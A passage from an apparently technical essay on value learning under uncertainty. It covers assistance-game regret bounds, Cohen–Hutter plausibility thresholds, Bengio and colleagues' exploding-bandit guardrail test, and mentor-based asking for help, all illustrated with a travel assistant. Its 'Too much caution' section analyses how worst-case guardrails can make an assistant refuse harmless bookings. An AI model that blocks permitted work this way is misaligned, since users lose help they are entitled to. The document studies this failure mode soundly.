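Another approach gives the assistant no prior and has it learn from rewards instead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human has some preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant observes. In the travel example, Nora might want something different each week, send a one-word request, and rate the trip the assistant books.

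The assistant only has to know which actions it can take and see the rewards that follow. It doesn't need a list of objectives, so the designers can't leave Nora's out. Its success is measured against the total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, a standard that doesn't involve a prior. One strategy specifies what the human does for each preference, and the other specifies how the assistant responds to each human action.

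With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs, far too many to check one by one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search because useful responses have diminishing returns. Adding one to the assistant's repertoire helps less if the existing responses already serve most of the human's preferences. This lets an efficient algorithm achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, minus a regret term.

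The size of that term depends on whether the two players agree on a code beforehand:

- Without a code, regret grows like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The human changes strategy only rarely, and the assistant adapts after each change.
- With a code, the human can announce a new strategy through a sequence of actions, and regret grows like √T, again apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate.

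If we ignore constants and logarithms, the average regret per round falls to 0.01 after 10,000 rounds with a code and 100 million without one. The number of possible preferences affects the running time but not these regret bounds, so the bounds contain no equivalent of ln(1/w).

The 63% limit exists because the computation is hard, so more data can't remove it. Suppose Nora can send only five different requests, so the assistant can give at most five different responses. Choosing the five that together satisfy the largest number of her possible preferences is a maximum coverage problem. Guaranteeing more than 63% of the best result for this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction with comparably low regret,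 unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all those problems (RP = NP). Specific games may be much easier, but in the worst case the pair could miss more than a third of the best possible reward forever.

Removing the prior also doesn't protect rare preferences. A preference that arises in only one round out of a million can add at most 1 to a total reward of up to a million, so the players can ignore it and still meet the standard. How often a preference arises now matters in much the same way as its prior mass did before.

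The guarantee assumes that nobody's preferences react to earlier rounds. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the players' past strategies, regret can grow in proportion to T. Against such an adversary, the players in a game with three preferences and two human actions lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average. Real preferences are unlikely to change this adversarially, but Nora might well lose interest in a destination because the assistant has sent her there too often.

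For value learning, the most demanding assumptions are that the human follows a particular algorithm and that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, including the rounds in which it makes mistakes. Real users won't follow the algorithm exactly. If Nora's ratings leave out something she cares about, the assistant will learn to maximise the ratings, with the same effect as if the prior had left it out.

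## Decision rules that keep low-probability objectives in play

An assistant that maximises expected reward multiplies what is at stake under each objective by that objective's probability, so it would trade away Nora's lifetime rail pass when the true objective had a probability of one in a million. It could instead keep a set of plausible objectives and refuse any action that is disastrous under any of them. If the true objective is in the set, the assistant keeps the pass, however improbable that objective is. An objective's probability then matters only for whether it enters the set and stays there, so the designers need to know how far bad luck can lower the true objective's probability.

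### How far the true objective can fall

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) relies on the same lemma as Bengio and colleagues. If the true hypothesis has a prior of w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δw. For example, if the emissions objective is the true one and has a prior of 10%, its posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.5%.

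The proof tracks the reciprocal of the posterior, which Liu and Li also used to study Thompson sampling. In this example it starts at 10. If Nora takes the train, the posterior rises to 31% and its reciprocal falls to 3.25. If she slips and takes the flight, the posterior falls to 2.7% and its reciprocal rises to 37. She takes the train 80% of the time, so the average after one choice is

0.8 × 3.25 + 0.2 × 37 = 10

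which is where it started. This is no coincidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior by p(x)/m(x), where p(x) is the true probability of choice x and m(x) is the learner's averaged prediction, so it multiplies the reciprocal by m(x)/p(x). Choice x happens with probability p(x), which cancels the denominator. The average multiplier is therefore the sum of m(x) over the choices that can happen, and that sum is at most 1. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

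Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the posterior to a share price. Suppose an investor buys at 1/w and sells only if the price reaches 1/(δw), which would multiply the investment by 1/δ. The price can't go below zero, so if it had more than a δ chance of getting that high, the investor would make a profit on average. That is impossible because the price never rises on average. The posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of falling below δw, since that happens exactly when the price rises above 1/(δw).

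This argument doesn't assume that observations are independent or that the hypotheses make different predictions, and it holds whatever the agent does. But the lemma doesn't guarantee that the posterior will ever rise. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it stays near the limit. The first observation has probability δ under the true hypothesis and 1 under the rival, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. With a prior of 1% and δ = 5%, the true hypothesis's posterior has a 5% chance of falling to 0.05% at the first step and staying there forever.

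### A threshold for plausible hypotheses

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced a rule that uses this lemma. The learner ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. With the original prior of 60% for cost, 30% for time and 10% for emissions, a learner with α = 0.2 keeps time, because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, but drops emissions, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three.

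The combined posterior is never more than 1, so the rule keeps every hypothesis with a posterior of α or more. If

α < δw

then the true hypothesis stays in the set for the learner's whole lifetime with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues use this to limit harm. While the true hypothesis is in the set, the true probability that an action causes harm can't exceed the highest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives. A guardrail that blocks actions on the basis of that maximum is then at least as strict as one that knows the truth.

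With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, w is about 0.001, so for δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005. The designers therefore need a lower bound on w to choose α. If w were 10⁻⁶, this α would be a thousand times too large, and the true hypothesis would probably start outside the set. It could still enter later, because the rule sets hypotheses aside without deleting them. Rising from 10⁻⁶ to 0.00005 takes 3.9 nats, or about nine of Nora's choices against the distant rival from the earlier examples, and the assistant might give up the rail pass before then.

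### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails of this kind on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. Each of the ten arms has ten random yes/no features that the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

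If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of a typical best arm, so pulling an arm that good causes an explosion about half the time. The agent prefers arms with high expected reward, which are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this setup to represent cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

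An episode lasts up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail estimates every arm's probability of exploding and blocks any arm whose estimate exceeds a limit. If it blocks all ten, the episode ends. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes.

| How the guardrail estimates harm | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| From the true list, which it knows | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
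| By averaging over the posterior | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, usually less reward than when it knows the list |
| From the one hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | About as cautious as the threshold rule with a low α |
| Highest estimate in the set, α near 0 | Few deaths, but little reward because it blocks almost everything |
| Highest estimate in the set, α near 1 | Frequent deaths because it rarely blocks anything |

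Even a guardrail that uses the true probabilities of harm can't make a 10% limit safe, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% chance of an explosion. Raising the limit, α, at first increased both reward and deaths. At 10%, reward eventually began to fall because so many episodes ended early.

At intermediate values of α, the threshold rule did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes worse on both deaths and reward and sometimes better on both. This is discouraging because a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, where the agent does very little. However, the experiment is small, and an agent that prefers the most dangerous arms is a hard case for any guardrail.

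Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the highest estimate in the set was above the true probability of harm. For this test the agent picked arms at random, with no blocking and no explosions. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/w, which is 95% at α = 0.00005 but gives no guarantee once α is above 0.001. At larger values of α, the measured frequency was well above this bound. But for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous arms, so a designer who checked only that figure would have been falsely reassured.

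### Too much caution

As the hypothesis space grows, the set is more likely to include a hypothesis under which a harmless action counts as harmful. Suppose each hypothesis in the set wrongly rules out 1% of harmless trips, independently of the others, and Nora's assistant has 20 harmless trips to choose from.

| Hypotheses in the set | Harmless trips that all of them allow | Chance that the assistant can book any of the 20 |
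|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.09% |

Real hypotheses overlap, so the decline would usually be slower. It can also be much faster, because two hypotheses are enough to stop an assistant that plans for the worst case. Suppose the set contains an objective and its exact reverse. A trip that is 5 points better than doing nothing under one is 5 points worse under the other, so no trip has a better worst case than doing nothing.

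Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed pair, in which Nora wants the opposite of what she really wants, is a rival of this kind. In practice, an α low enough to guarantee that the true pair stays in the set will also keep the reversed pair, however much data arrives, so the designers would have to rule out the reversed pair in the prior.

In the kitchen experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a milder form of caution, penalising the loss of future options when the agent chose its next action but not when it evaluated whole plans. The agent could therefore start on a plan with large effects and pause before the step that would use up the flour. But an improbable objective still has little influence on that penalty.

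### A mentor who shows what is safe

Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing overcaution with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea they take from Cohen and Hutter. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a prior over world-models, which predict both what will happen and what reward will follow, and another prior over the mentor's possible policies. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until they cover a share β of its posterior, such as 95%.
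2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across those models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. It lets the mentor act if that figure beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The agent can avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. Suppose nobody has ever exchanged Nora's rail pass, and one of the agent's hypotheses matches the true world-model until someone does, after which it predicts zero reward forever. The two make identical predictions until the exchange, so the ratio of their probabilities, c, doesn't change before then. As long as the zero-reward hypothesis is among the models in step 1, the worst case for exchanging the pass is zero reward, so the agent does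 something else or asks.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause such an event is at most

(1 − β)/(cw)

If w and c are both one in a thousand, keeping this below 5% requires a β of at least 99.999995%. The gap 1 − β has the same role as α, and the designers again need to know how small w might be.

Leike and Hutter's "hell" hypothesis worked in the same way, but it trapped an agent in a bad policy. Here, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also avoid booking Nora's first trip to Portugal, but the mentor can book one and so refute the hypothesis that it ends in disaster. The agent can also learn to do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, and the agent comes to choose the better one more than half the time.

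An assistant that maximises expected reward may never ask a question, because asking is worthwhile only if the assistant considers the true objective probable enough. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor often at first, but its probability of asking goes to zero. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on the total number of questions, and they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments.

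Cohen and colleagues later proved a limit for an agent that only imitates. For each action, their imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in its set assigns to the demonstrator taking that action. It acts with those probabilities and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to the demonstrator booking the train and 30% to booking the flight, while another assigns 40% and 60%. The imitator then books the train with probability 40%, books the flight with probability 30% and asks with probability 30%.

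If q is the probability of asking at each step, the expected total of q³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³

Since α has to be smaller than w, this limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Making w a thousand times smaller multiplies it by at least a trillion but adds only 6.9 nats to the limit on prediction error. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w disappointing and don't know whether a better one is possible.

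The paper's own example suggests the limit is extremely loose. An employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each with a different probability of wanting each of four features, such as a Michelin star. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching those probabilities. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the employee and uses an α of 10⁻¹⁴. The formula gives a limit of about 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulations, each with about 12,300 requests, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. The true model was in the imitator's set and the problem was very regular, so real users would probably need more questions.

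Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the true world-model, or something close to it, and a posterior that a computer can calculate. Their agent has no prior and instead assumes that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Its score is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. They prove that the assumption about similar situations isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

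The agent can succeed if it is also given a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's. Its rate of asking and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor then go to zero. This removes the need to estimate w but still assumes realisability, and the designers can still leave the mentor's policy out of the class. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same approach to environments where actions have permanent effects. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in states close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help elsewhere.

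### Planning for the worst reward function

Early work on value learning used similar caution without any guarantee. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and writes a reward function for those surfaces. The robot then encounters lava. Every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the robot has learned nothing about whether the designer minds lava. It draws a sample of reward functions from its posterior and chooses the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

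In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It usually avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and saw each patch of ground only as 50 noisy measurements. Both robots did worse when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that sorted all ground into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. Inference became harder for the cautious robot, because it had to find a reward function based on the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

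The method has no threshold like α, but the sampling has a similar effect. A sample of 10,000 will usually miss an objective with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst-case rule then treats that objective as if its probability were zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot did better when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of over a whole route. They suggest this is because a single sampled reward function then needs to be right about only one type of ground.

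Worst-case planning also depends on where each objective's zero point is, unlike maximising expected reward. Suppose one objective gives the train 10 points and the flight 8, and another gives the train 1 and the flight 2. The flight has the better worst case, 2 against 1. If we add 10 points to both trips under the second objective, the flight still scores higher under that objective, but the train now has the better worst case, 10 against 8. Designers therefore have to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three, and typical behaviour in the training environment worked best in their tests. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

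They also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to fix this. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds such queries to risk-averse planning.

### Choosing α without knowing w

With a threshold rule, the true objective still needs prior mass, but the amount no longer depends on the stakes. When the assistant maximised expected reward, it needed a probability of at least 0.1% to protect the rail pass, because the possible loss was 1,000 times the gain. With a threshold, the true objective needs a prior above α/δ. This is an improvement because the designers can choose α but not how much Nora stands to lose.

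Designers can sometimes work out a suitable α from w, the prior probability of the true objective. With N equally likely objectives, w is 1/N. With a simplicity prior, they need an upper bound on the length of the true objective's description. If they are confident that it takes at most 100 bits, then for δ = 0.05 they need an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on estimating w. No α helps if w is zero, and they concede that in many settings it is unrealistic to assume that the true model is in the prior at all.

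If the data distinguish the objectives, choosing an extremely small α for safety delays the removal of false ones less than it might seem. Making α a million times smaller lets a false objective fall another 13.8 nats behind before it leaves the set, which takes about 30 more choices if the objective gets Nora's preferences backwards and about 5,900 if it is the close rival. But an objective that fits the data as well as the true one may never leave. Bengio and colleagues want this for the hypotheses about real and recorded harm, so that the assistant avoids both harming Nora and tampering with the log. The same rule would also keep any number of baseless objections to harmless trips.

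The designers will notice if α is too small, because the assistant will refuse to book anything. If α is too large, the assistant will seem to work well until it does something the true objective would have ruled out. Commercial pressure will therefore tend to push α up, and the designers will get no warning when they lose the guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues, like Cohen and Hutter, suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If w starts at 10⁻⁶, watching 40 of Nora's choices typically raises the true objective to 99% against the distant rival, so α can be nearly 0.05 instead of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Only the logarithm of w then matters again. However, the designers can see only that some objective has reached 99%, not whether it is the true one. If Nora hates jet lag and all 40 trips were within Europe, an objective that ignores jet lag could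 have reached 99% while the true one was still at one in a million. Raising α to 0.05 would then remove the true objective from the set just before she asks for a trip to Tokyo.
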